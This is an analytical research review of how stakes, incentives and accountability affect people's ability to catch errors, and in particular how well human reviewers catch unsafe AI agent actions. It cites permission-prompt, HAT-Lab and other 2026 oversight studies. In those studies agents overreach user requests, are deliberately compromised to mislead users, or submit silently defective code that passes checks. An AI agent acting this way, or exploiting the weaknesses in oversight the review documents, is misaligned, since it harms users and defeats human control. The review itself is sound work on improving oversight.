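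The clinics' false alarm rate for the test images is suspiciously high, given that the participating radiologists wrongly recalled only about 9% of healthy women in their everyday work. The test images must have been unusually hard to dismiss. If the sampling favoured women whom clinics had wrongly recalled, the test results would look better for the same reason as in Soh's study.

### What the study seems to ask for

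Radiologists may also recall women more readily when the decision won't affect a real patient. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five readers with no limit on recalls recalled between 18.5% and 34% of the women. The Australian standard for a first screening is about 10%. The paper suggests that the readers recalled more women because they knew no patient would actually come back. But they may also have expected extra cancers, and they lacked the women's histories and earlier images. Some recalls are correct, so a test set with extra cancers would justify some of the increase.

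The absence of patients may be part of why these radiologists were more cautious in the study, whereas the absence of consequences probably made Anthropic's testers less cautious. The difference may lie in the task each group was given. The radiologists were there to find cancer, and a needless recall had no consequences. The testers were there to write code, and a refusal got in the way. Without real consequences, people may lean towards what they think the researchers want. Studies could therefore overstate the catch rate at work when researchers openly ask people to catch unsafe actions, and understate it when they hide that aim behind another task.

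This also complicates comparisons between people and AI. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* warns that human readers may recall more women for further assessment when they know a test set contains extra cancers, and that the AI is unlikely to react this way.

Where people take a test seems to matter very little by itself. The five readers whom Soh and colleagues tested both at work and in a study setting gave similar ratings in each. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own workplaces and found no significant difference in overall performance. No patient's care depended on the answers in either setting. Experimenters should probably not expect different results from moving a test into a realistic office without changing what happens after a mistake.

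Even a test that measures average performance accurately may predict individual performance poorly. Miglioretti and colleagues compared radiologists' rankings on the test with their rankings in clinical work. Across all the test sets, the correlation was 0.15 for catch rates and 0.14 for correctly clearing healthy women, and both could have been due to chance. The correlation for catch rates was 0.46 on sets with fewer and subtler cancers, when the researchers counted the images that an expert panel would have recalled.

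Some of this weakness comes from noise in the clinical figures. The radiologists had read an average of 26 cancers each over three years, so luck alone could easily move a person's catch rate by six or seven percentage points. Still, a company that chose reviewers by their scores on an easy test full of dangers might not get the people who do best on a routine shift.

### Logging in to one's own bank account

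Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, came closer to isolating the stakes. They paid 67 customers of one bank $25 each to carry out simple online banking tasks at Harvard, such as finding the date of the last statement. Most of the participants were students. During three of the logins, software on the laptop imitated the signs of a fake website, each more obvious than the last:

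- The browser stopped showing the padlock and the "https" that indicate an encrypted connection.
- A picture that the customer had chosen, and that the bank displayed to prove its identity, disappeared. A notice said that the bank was upgrading the feature.
- A full-page warning replaced the password page and recommended closing the site.

One group used their own bank accounts. The other two groups played a doctor with an invented account, and one of them also read that the doctor wanted to keep the password out of the wrong hands. The laptop's real connection to the bank was secure, so nobody's money was in danger, but the people using their own accounts couldn't see that. The table shows how many people withheld their passwords, excluding those whose behaviour the researchers could not confirm.

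| Sign of danger | Own account | Invented account | Invented account, told that security mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of encryption | 0 of 27 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Picture missing | 2 of 25 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 17 |
| Full-page warning | 14 of 22 | 8 of 18 | 5 of 17 |

No one whose own account was at risk acted on the missing padlock. With only 27 people in that group, the true rate could still be as high as about one in eight. A few participants mentioned the encryption signs in a questionnaire afterwards, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Nearly everyone also logged in when the picture was missing, even though the bank had repeatedly told its customers not to.

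The full-page warning stopped 64% of the people using their own accounts and 37% of all the role players. Schechter and colleagues also counted how many signs of danger each person ignored, and the people using their own accounts ignored fewer (p = 0.037).

That result is fragile. The fairest comparison is with the role players who read nothing about security, because only the account differed between those groups. In that comparison, the figures for the full-page warning are 64% and 44%, and the difference in scores could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The combined result is significant only because the role players who read that security mattered did worse than those who read nothing about it, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the extra paragraph about the doctor may have made the situation feel more fictional.

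The analysis of the full-page warning also excluded three people, all from the group using their own accounts. They said they had entered their passwords, but the software had no record of it. If they did enter them, the warning stopped 56% of the group, and the gap between this group and the role players shrinks to 19 percentage points, which chance could explain. If they did not, the warning stopped 68%, and the gap is 31 points.

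Other features of the study could have hidden part of a real effect. A few role players forgot their instructions and logged in to their own accounts, but the researchers still counted them as role players. Five more bank customers did not take part, saying they could not remember their passwords or the answers to their security questions. Schechter and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have been unwilling to enter these on an unfamiliar computer, which would have removed some of the most cautious people from the study.

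*Commentary on new usable security research*, a post on Andrew Patrick's website, objects mainly that the study ignored the psychology of taking part in research and therefore exaggerated how often people disregard such signs in real life. Schechter and colleagues concede that this might be so, because participants may have felt safe at a university, may have felt obliged to finish the tasks for their $25, and had a consent form promising that sensitive information would not be recorded. But people at home may have more reason to press on, such as a bill to pay. The objection applies more to the percentages than to the comparison between groups, since all three groups were in the same study. If the people using their own accounts trusted Harvard to protect them, they felt only part of the risk they would have felt at home, and the comparison understates the effect of real stakes.

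The full-page warning was also the hardest sign to overlook, because participants had to click past it and type in their username again to continue. Role players who did so had probably seen the danger, or at least the word "recommended", and decided that protecting an imaginary doctor's password wasn't worth the trouble. Schechter and colleagues describe an earlier study by Whalen and Inkpen in which many people ignored the security signs because the login and card details belonged to the experiment, not to them. At least some of the 910 approvals in Anthropic's study may have the same explanation.

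The odds that a person heeded the full-page warning were roughly two to three times higher with a real account than with an invented one. If real stakes increased the odds of a refusal by the same factor among Anthropic's testers, their catch rate would rise from 13.6% to roughly 26% to 32%. The true increase could be much larger or close to zero, because the banking study included few people. If testers treated permission prompts as bank customers treated the padlock, the rate would hardly increase.

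In phishing experiments, the appearance of a danger can matter a lot even when the stakes stay the same. Schechter and colleagues describe one in which researchers sent fake emails to students who had not agreed to take part. When the message seemed to come from a friend, 72% responded, compared with 16% when it came from an unknown address. The students' own details appeared to be at risk whichever sender they saw, yet this 56-point difference is about twice the effect of using one's own account. In a laboratory study where role players had to protect someone else's passwords, fake websites fooled people 34% of the time. That rate falls between the two field figures, so comparing laboratory and field studies that used different attacks reveals little about the effect of stakes.

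### Umpires and the calls that decide games

Stakes also vary within a job. In Major League Baseball, the umpire behind home plate makes about 120 calls a game on pitches that the batter doesn't swing at. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball passes through an invisible box called the strike zone, and otherwise it is called a "ball". Cameras have recorded the position of each pitch since 2008, so researchers can check every call.

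In *The Dynamics of Inattention in the (Baseball) Field* (2021), Archsmith, Heyes and colleagues examined about three million calls by 127 baseball umpires, who were correct 84% of the time. They measured a call's importance by how much the home team's chance of winning would differ between a "ball" and a "strike", using five million simulated games to estimate those chances. The average call shifts the chance of winning by 1.4 percentage points, and only one call in a hundred shifts it by more than about eight points.

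Umpires were more accurate when more depended on the call. A call of roughly average importance was correct about half a percentage point more often than one that made no difference to the result. If the relationship stays linear, a call that shifts the chance of winning by eight percentage points would be correct about three percentage points more often, which would remove almost a fifth of the errors.

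The improvement probably comes more from telling balls and strikes apart better than from a changed threshold for calling a strike. This measure treats a wrongly called strike and a wrongly called ball as equally harmful, so a more important pitch makes both errors worse by the same amount. Like a larger bonus for every correct answer, that gives an umpire a reason to look harder but no reason to favour either call.

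An important call might also be easier or harder than an unimportant one. Archsmith and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing calls within the same game, where the umpire, teams and stadium are the same. They also allowed for differences between innings, the nine rounds of play in a normal game. The estimate hardly changed when they accounted for the speed, spin, movement and type of each pitch, or for the identities of the players.

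The list of pitch characteristics leaves out how close the ball came to the edge of the strike zone, which seems to matter most. Umpires rarely get a pitch wrong unless it is near the edge. A batter with two strikes is out after a third, so he has good reason to swing at anything close, and the pitches he leaves for the umpire tend to be obvious. Calls with two strikes are also often important, so some of the apparent gain in attention could come from easier pitches.

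### Does attention run out?

Archsmith and colleagues also tested whether care over one call comes at the expense of others. For each call, they added up the importance of the earlier calls in the same half-inning, the period in which one team bats, and estimated the total importance of the calls still to come. Umpires made more mistakes after a run of important calls and when they could expect important ones soon. An average amount of importance in past calls, compared with none, lowered accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, and an average amount in expected future calls lowered it by about 0.6 points. In the version published in 2025, they again report that umpires take more care over important calls and make more errors later.

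After the break of about two minutes between half-innings, important calls from the previous inning had no measurable effect on later calls, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a tiny effect. If reviewers of AI agents respond in the same way, short breaks could be an easy way to protect them from the after-effects of difficult decisions. But a developer with a queue of prompts has to choose to stop, whereas baseball's breaks are regular and compulsory.

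Umpires may be less accurate before important calls because they face harder pitches then, rather than because they are saving their attention. A batter with no strikes risks little by letting a doubtful pitch go by, which gives the umpire a hard call when many of the inning's important calls may still be ahead. Archsmith and colleagues did not separately control for the number of balls and strikes, because their measure of importance depends on it.

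If the estimates are right, stakes mostly shift an umpire's attention from some calls to others. The half-point gain on an average call is smaller than the combined loss of about 0.8 points from the important calls before and after it. This comparison is rough, because every real game has important calls. But it shows why catching more high-stakes actions does not guarantee a higher catch rate over a whole shift. A developer who knows that an agent will touch the production database in the afternoon might read that command closely and skim more of the others.

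The umpires who responded most to important calls also tended to lose the most accuracy before and after them, which fits the idea that attention is limited. However, the three estimates for each umpire come from a single calculation, so their chance errors could create some of this pattern. The response to importance was weakest in the ninth inning, when the average call mattered most. Archsmith and colleagues suggest that tired umpires may be less able to raise their effort. Alternatively, further increases in importance may have less effect once a call already matters a lot.

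Umpires also always have something at stake. They can earn $350,000 a year before bonuses, the league grades their calls, and television viewers can see their mistakes. The study therefore compares high stakes with higher ones. It can't show how much worse the same umpires would do in an unrecorded practice game, where their attention might drop much more.

### Which comparison is closest to reviewing an agent?

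Radiologists and umpires are specialists whose main task is to make judgements, and they probably try fairly hard even when little depends on a single decision. A developer using a coding agent is trying to do something else and sees the permission prompt as an interruption. The bank customers are more like the developer, and their results are also the best evidence here that a study without stakes can understate how well people detect danger. Radiologists may be the better guide for a company that employs full-time reviewers to watch its agents, and they don't consistently perform better in either the clinic or the laboratory.

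| Comparison | Result with more at stake | What else differed | Support for a gap between studies and real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gur and colleagues: clinic and laboratory | Better performance, less spread between readers | Software help in the clinic, more cancers in the laboratory | Weak support that studies understate detection |
| Soh and colleagues: clinic and test sets | Lower median catch rate, similar false alarms | Researchers chose cases by their clinical result, more cancers in the test | Weak support that studies overstate detection |
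| Miglioretti and colleagues: clinic and test sets | Almost the same catch rate, more false alarms | Mostly different radiologists, poorer images in the test | Little sign of a gap in catch rates |
| Schechter and colleagues: missing padlock | 0% heeded it in every group | Familiarity with the account | No sign of a gap for this kind of danger |
| Schechter and colleagues: full-page warning | 64% heeded it, against 37% of role players | Half the role players read that security mattered | Moderate support that studies understate detection |
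| Archsmith and colleagues: calls within a game | About 0.5 points more accurate at average importance than at none | Possibly easier pitches | Indirect, because every call had real consequences |

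## What happens when incentives are varied in studies of people checking AI?

An experimenter can isolate the effect of stakes by giving everyone the same task and AI system and randomly choosing who has something to gain or lose. The studies of radiologists, bank customers and umpires could not quite isolate this effect. Researchers rarely run such experiments, and many offer no reward for accuracy. In 41 of the 88 papers covered by the review *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), researchers mentioned a base payment but no bonus.

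Most experiments that vary incentives are about overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when the person's own judgement, or a check, would have led to a better result. For example, a developer who approves a dangerous command without reading it is overrelying on the agent that proposed it.

### When it pays to accept bad advice

Overreliance need not be a mistake in reasoning. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a model of someone who sees an AI system's answer and can either accept it or work out the problem alone. The AI is right with probability P_AI, and the person working alone is right with probability P_H. A correct answer earns a reward, a wrong one costs a penalty, and working alone takes effort that has its own cost. The two choices are worth, on average:

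- **Accepting the answer:** P_AI × reward − (1 − P_AI) × penalty
- **Working alone:** P_H × reward − (1 − P_H) × penalty − effort

Subtracting one line from the other shows that accepting is at least as good when (P_AI − P_H) × (reward + penalty) is no lower than −effort. Dividing by the reward plus the penalty gives the rule:

$$P_{AI} \geq P_H - \frac{\text{effort}}{\text{reward} + \text{penalty}}$$

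The fraction is how much accuracy a rational person will give up to avoid the work. Suppose the person is right 80% of the time when working alone, and would pay 5 cents to avoid the work.

| Reward and penalty, each | Accuracy given up | Accepts any AI that is right at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | All of it | 0% of the time |
| 10 cents | 25 points | 55% of the time |
| $1 | 2.5 points | 77.5% of the time |
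| $10 | 0.25 points | 79.75% of the time |

Higher stakes shrink the gap but never close it unless the work takes no effort. In a study with 10 cents at stake, this person could sensibly follow an AI that is wrong 45% of the time, though an observer would call that careless.

The rule fits agent oversight less well because it applies the same penalty to every kind of error. When 1% of actions are unsafe and payoffs are equal, a reviewer with a d' of 2 who examines every action and sets the best threshold is right about 99.05% of the time, compared with 99% for one who approves everything. The reward and penalty together would have to be about $2,000 for that gain to justify $1 of effort per action. At ordinary stakes, checking is worthwhile only if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, which is usually true of agents but not of the tasks in these experiments.

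### Mazes and facts

In an earlier experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether larger rewards reduce overreliance on AI (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). They gave 114 people large mazes and an AI system that predicted the correct exit, sometimes wrongly. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order.

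People accepted fewer wrong predictions when they earned 50 cents a maze than when they earned 1 cent. The published estimate appears to be in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 2.5 times as high at 1 cent as at 50 cents, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 4.3. The range is wide partly because each person seems to have seen only two wrong predictions at each rate. The contrast between the rates may also exaggerate the effect, since people who have just earned 50 cents a maze have less reason to work hard on one for 1 cent.

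Half of the participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, so they could check a prediction by following the line to see whether it crossed a wall. The drawing reduced overreliance considerably more than the fifty-fold increase in pay did, so in terms of Holstein's rule, lowering the effort worked better than raising the stakes. In a small related test, the route changed colour after it passed through a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong prediction.

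Mazes are unusually well suited to incentives, because nearly anyone can solve one with enough patience and a wall clearly shows that a route is blocked. Checking facts is less clear-cut. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind paid people to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. Some worked unaided, while others saw evidence that an AI assistant had found, with or without its reasoning and verdicts. In the versions with a bonus, anyone who completed at least six ratings with 80% accuracy received an extra hour's pay.

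The bonus made people slower but not measurably more accurate on the hardest sentences, which the assistant judged correctly about 60% of the time. Unaided raters got 68.9% right with the bonus and 67.3% without it. Raters who saw only the evidence got 72.4% with the bonus and 73.3% without it. Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts overrelied on it most often. They also did no better with the bonus, and they still did much worse than unaided raters on the sentences the assistant got wrong.

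The bonus may have helped unaided raters on the sentences that the assistant got wrong, which were also harder for people. Their accuracy on these sentences rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but the difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and is one of several comparisons. The overall result for unaided raters is also imprecise, with the data fitting anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 8. All raters, with or without a bonus, had also read why fact-checking matters and been told to put quality before quantity, which may have reduced the bonus's effect.

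Practice may have helped more than a bonus. When Jain and colleagues later repeated the unaided task without a bonus, raters from the same pool were 74.1% accurate on these sentences. Many of them had done similar work by then.

### A bonus that nobody earned

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that looks most like evidence that incentives don't help. In it, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with help from an AI model. Each person received four questions, and the model's first answer was right for three of them. A randomly chosen half of the participants learned that they could earn a £6 bonus on top of about £18 for taking part. The bonus offer had no significant effect on their accuracy or on how far they moved towards the model's answer.

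The £6 bonus, however, did not depend on whether participants answered correctly. Recchia and colleagues took a record of each person's conversation with the model, told an AI model to imitate the person's way of questioning, and tested it on 72 similar questions. The participant earned the bonus only if this raised the imitator's accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, from 75% to 85%. Nobody succeeded, though one person's imitator reached 84.9%.

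A participant who wanted the money therefore had no clear way to get it. Being right about Lojban was neither necessary nor sufficient, and participants could not watch the imitator at work and adjust. People work harder for a bonus when they can see how effort leads to it. The experiment was also rather small for this purpose. With 384 answers per group, it would have missed a true improvement of six percentage points about half the time. The null result is good evidence that a distant and puzzling bonus does little, but it is weak evidence about reviewers who would lose a database if they missed an unsafe action.

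A second study by Recchia and colleagues offered a much better bonus, but its comparison was weaker because it was between successive waves of participants. Freelancers saw an AI model's answer to each of 48 questions of the same types, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. The first 67 people earned $17.50 per question. The next 39 earned the same, plus $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions, or up to $675. In the groups whose only help was the AI's answer, accuracy was 74% in both waves. Accepting the AI's answer every time would have scored 75%.

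Even $675 gave people less reason to catch errors than it seems, because someone who followed the AI would have earned three quarters of it anyway. If careful checking could raise accuracy from 75% to 85%, it would earn them only another $1.50 per question on average. Yin and colleagues analysed this problem with paying for correct outputs. Better performance was still possible, since two people in a group of ten who never saw the AI's answer scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than all 106 people in the main study.

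After searching online, the freelancers often became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including in the wave with the $15 bonuses. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and confirming each one can make the conclusion look sounder, so extra effort can increase people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

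The bonus was introduced in the second wave along with new instructions, so their effects can't be separated. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) has the same problem with two pilot studies in which people answered exam questions alone or with a chatbot. The first pilot had 100 participants and no bonus, while the second had 60 and paid 10 cents per correct answer. On the mathematics questions, accuracy was higher in the second pilot in 19 of 27 comparisons, by about 3 percentage points overall, and the conversations were slightly longer.

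If the bonus did nothing and the comparisons were independent, at least 19 of 27 would favour it about 3% of the time. They weren't independent, though, since the same people contributed to several of them. A deeper problem is that nobody chose at random who would take part in which pilot. The people available on a recruitment site one week may be more able, or less hurried, than those available the next. The second pilot also asked participants repeatedly to confirm that they wouldn't use outside tools, and warned that breaking the rule could affect their pay. That alone could have made them take the task more seriously. Random assignment would have spread such differences over both groups except for the luck of the draw, and a margin of error allows for luck. No margin of error allows for a different week or a new page of instructions. (Jain's groups with both AI assistance and a bonus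 also ran a week after the groups without a bonus.)

### Ten cents and "I don't know"

The best evidence comes from three large experiments with random assignment. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Only some participants had access to the AI's answers. Separately, some gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while others had no money at stake. Anyone could decline to answer at no cost.

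| Participants | AI advice | "I don't know", no stakes | "I don't know", stakes | Correct, no stakes | Correct, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 812 | None | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| 812 | On request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 843 | None | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| 843 | On request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| 853 | None | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| 853 | Shown automatically | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

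With AI advice available, the ten-cent stakes raised accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points in every experiment. Without advice, they raised accuracy only in the first. The money couldn't help people with details they had never noticed, such as the colour of a turtle, but it could make some of them less willing to trust the AI's answer. People with money at stake also asked for advice less often, on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4 in the first experiment and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the second. In the third, they couldn't avoid the advice, but the stakes still helped them reject it.

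These accuracy results were exploratory. Marcoccia and colleagues had instead predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to say "I don't know", which it did not. But the same pattern of accuracy appeared in three separate samples, which is much more convincing than a single unplanned finding.

The stakes corrected only a small part of the problem. In the last experiment, participants with both advice and stakes answered 14% of the questions correctly, declined 7%, and got 79% wrong. The average person lost about 39 cents over six questions and would have done better to decline them all. Because gains and losses were equal, it made sense to answer only when at least 50% sure. In the first experiment, the stakes made people with AI advice a little warier of the AI, but they rated their confidence at about 75 out of 100 whether or not money was at stake,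 so most probably thought they were following that policy.

Larger stakes might have had a larger effect. The base fee was only 30 pence, less than the 60-cent penalty for six wrong answers, and participants may have doubted that anyone would collect the difference. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite experiments published in 2026 by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied an AI system's accuracy. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and incentives did not eliminate this pattern.

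### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein's rule suggests another remedy. Instead of raising the stakes, an employer could add a bonus for correct answers that people reach on their own, which changes the rule to:

$$P_{AI} \geq P_H + \frac{\text{bonus} \times P_H - \text{effort}}{\text{reward} + \text{penalty}}$$

For the person who is right 80% of the time and values the effort at 5 cents, a bonus of 6.25 cents exactly offsets that effort. A bonus of 10 cents is too large. With a reward and penalty of 10 cents each, it would lead this person to reject any AI that is right less than 95% of the time, even though they are right only 80% of the time themselves.

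Holstein and colleagues tested two such bonuses on 180 people, 60 for each payment scheme. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or classify the image themselves. Everyone could earn up to £1.80 on top of a £1 fee, and nobody lost money for errors. The fixed bonus applied to every image, while the targeted bonus applied only to the half where the AI's confidence was low.

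| | Standard pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra if the person chose to classify the image | None | 3p | 6p on eligible images |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accepted the AI's answer, all images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted it where people outperform the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accepted it where the AI outperforms people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
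| Correct, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to classify, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses made people far less willing to accept the AI's answer, but much of that drop was on images where accepting it was the better choice. Overreliance in the strict sense, meaning acceptance on images where people outperform the AI, fell from 22.1% to 15.4% with one bonus and 13.1% with the other. The overall acceptance rates also call for caution, because the fixed bonus's rate of 13.0% is lower than its rate for any of the three types of image it combines. Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to people whose behaviour varied less, which would include anyone who never accepted the AI's answer.

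The effects on accuracy are less certain than reported. Holstein and colleagues describe the targeted bonus's one-point improvement as highly significant, but it is only 0.09 standard deviations, a difference chance could easily produce between two groups of 60. Their test statistic is about ten times larger than normal for a difference of this size, apparently because the calculation treated the weights as additional people. The 7.4-point gain on images where people outperform the AI is more promising, at 0.25 standard deviations, but by the usual calculation it could also be due to chance. The fall in acceptance is too large for this problem to cast doubt on it.

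The last row of the table shows how people gamed the fixed bonus by choosing to classify an image themselves and then submitting the answer the AI had just shown them. One participant admitted doing this even when the AI was right, "in order to receive the bonus". The 45.4% overstates the gaming, because people who classify nearly every image themselves will often reach the AI's answer on their own. But copying would also explain why this group finished the most images and did not gain accuracy.

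A company could make the same mistake with permission prompts. If it paid reviewers for each script they opened before approving a command, they would open many scripts even when doing so didn't help. The targeted bonus reduced this waste by paying for independent work only where it was most likely to help, but it depended on the AI signaling when it might be wrong. An agent that has confidently misunderstood its instructions, or is acting against its operators' wishes, would give no such signal.

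### Having to answer for the result

Psychologists who study aviation have varied accountability instead of money. They distinguish two errors that people make with automated aids. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's advice without checking it against other information, or even though other information contradicts it.

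Both are common when little is at stake. Skitka, in *Automation*, describes a simulated flight task in which 80 students watched gauges and a map, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed 2.4 of the six on average, while students without it missed 0.2 of the same events. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.9 of them, although they knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always correct. (The aid was still worth having, because it raised the total number of correct responses.)

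Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied accountability in a study published in 2000. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with the automated aid. It therefore matters what people are accountable for. A developer whose manager asks only whether the feature shipped on time has a reason to approve the next prompt quickly.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues got a different result with professional pilots. In *Automation bias* (1998), they imposed accountability on pilots in simulated flights and found no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. This finding came from an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable.

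One explanation for the difference is that students begin an experiment with no responsibility for the outcome, so it is easy to make them feel accountable. Pilots already have years of training in taking responsibility, so an interview with a researcher adds little. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when they were held accountable. If this explanation is right, holding paid testers accountable could change a study's results considerably, while a company might gain much less by reminding its engineers that they are responsible for production systems.

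### Effort, threshold and accuracy

In these experiments, stakes changed people's effort more reliably than they changed anything else. Fact-checkers offered a bonus took longer, chatbot users had slightly longer conversations, and people with 10 cents at stake asked the AI for fewer answers. Accuracy improved mainly when people could do better by distrusting the AI or by finishing work they might otherwise have skipped, and improved little, if at all, when they had to find out something difficult.

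The improvements that do appear are similar in size. In Marcoccia's experiments, the stakes multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5 to 2.2 for people with AI advice. In the maze experiment, the larger bonus cut the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by a factor of about 2.5. If the odds of refusing a dangerous command rose by similar factors, the catch rate in Anthropic's study would rise from 13.6% to between 19% and 28%. This is a guess about the effect of small payments, and a threat to someone's own work could have a larger effect.

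Much less is known about how incentives affect people's thresholds. Marcoccia's participants said "I don't know" a little more often when a wrong answer cost money, which suggests a more cautious threshold for answering. None of these experiments reports separate catch and false alarm rates for people with and without an incentive, so incentives may have made people more suspicious of all advice. Participants offered bonuses in Holstein's study also turned down more of the good advice.

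Trusting AI less does not always help, even for experts. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays to diagnose and varied whether they saw AI predictions and the patient's history. The radiologists' contracts allowed for incentives, but the main treatments varied information, not incentives. The predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them did not improve average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same image. Stakes that made these doctors rely more on their own judgement could have made their diagnoses worse.

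Judging an answer or an image also differs from stopping an agent's action. In these experiments, the AI was wrong often enough for people to expect errors, from 25% of the time in Recchia's studies to nearly always in Marcoccia's. A good agent takes unsafe actions much less often. Participants also just had to get the answer right, and they lost only time by disagreeing with the AI, whereas a developer who refuses a command holds up their own work.

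## How far do current studies of AI agent oversight carry over to real work?

Researchers have not yet varied the stakes for people who approve an AI agent's actions. They have measured how often these people catch problems when little depends on the decision. By late 2026, they had used enough different methods to show how much factors other than stakes affect the results.

Anthropic's testers and the players of Wauters's browser game decided whether individual commands could run. Four other studies from 2026 tested different kinds of oversight. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people use an agent for tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email in a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab. In every task, the researchers had compromised the agent so that it misled its user. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*,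 Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers approved or denied 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Programmers checked a coding agent's work in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The work sometimes had a "silent" defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks.

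| Study | Reviewers | Pay | Did they know what to look for? | Share of unsafe or faulty items | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers | Paid, terms not published | No | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Li and colleagues (HAT-Lab) | 303 people recruited online | €9 an hour | No, apart from general warnings | Every task | 8.6% noticed with the weakest warning, 14.1% overall | No safe tasks to measure it |
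| Wauters (Scale X game) | Players of about 40,000 games | None | Yes | About 34% | About 66% | 43% to 59% for three often-refused safe commands |
| Yan | 34 people who approved every action | $10 | They knew the user's goals | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | None | They knew they were judging requests | 50% | 45% to 76%, depending on the display | 8% to 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Paid for their time | They knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code | A third silent, a third visible | 39% of silent defects | Not reported |

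The catch rates range from about 9% to 76%. None of these people could expect to earn more by catching a problem or cause real harm by missing one, so stakes hardly varied and can't explain the spread. Stakes may still matter a good deal, since their effect can't be measured without varying them. But the difference between Anthropic's 14% and the game's 66% is much larger than the effects of money in experiments on AI advice.

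### Why the catch rates differ so much

Prevalence alone could account for the gap between the testers and the players, without any difference in skill or stakes. Suppose a reviewer has a d' of 2, counts both kinds of error as equally bad and sets the best threshold. When 2% of commands are unsafe, roughly the rate a tester had seen if the dangerous command came after 50 harmless ones, the reviewer catches about 17% of the unsafe ones. When 34% are unsafe, as in the game, the reviewer catches about 75%. These results are close to the real figures partly by luck, because the testers had no way to know how common dangerous commands were and the players also had a warning.

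The players' catch rate in the game came with many false alarms. They refused 45% of requests to clear out old build files, a routine chore, and 43% of requests to free a network port that a crashed program might be holding. Developers who refused routine commands that often would get very little use out of an agent, so people probably say no less readily at work than they did in the game.

Yan's results suggest that prevalence alone may not explain how often people catch unsafe actions. In another version of the study, an AI model approved some of the safe actions itself and passed the other ten to the participant. These participants saw 7 unsafe actions out of 10, compared with 7 out of 18 for people who reviewed every action, yet their catch rate was slightly lower (53.9%). With only 44 and 34 people in the two groups, the difference could be due to chance. People may also need feedback,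 or more than a few minutes, to learn how common unsafe actions are.

HAT-Lab offers some evidence on warnings. Li and colleagues showed some participants a single notice at the start, others a reminder beside each of the agent's replies, and others an alert that interrupted them when the output looked suspicious. The three groups noticed 8.6%, 20% and 25% of the problems, respectively. The alert helped most where a problem was easy to confirm. It raised the share noticed from 6% to 40% for writing a cover letter, but only from 8% to 15% for planning a trip.

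These comparisons are rough because only about 20 people did each task with the alert, and because the paper describes three groups of roughly 100 in its methods but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. An alert that appears only when something looks wrong also does some of the reviewer's work of spotting problems.

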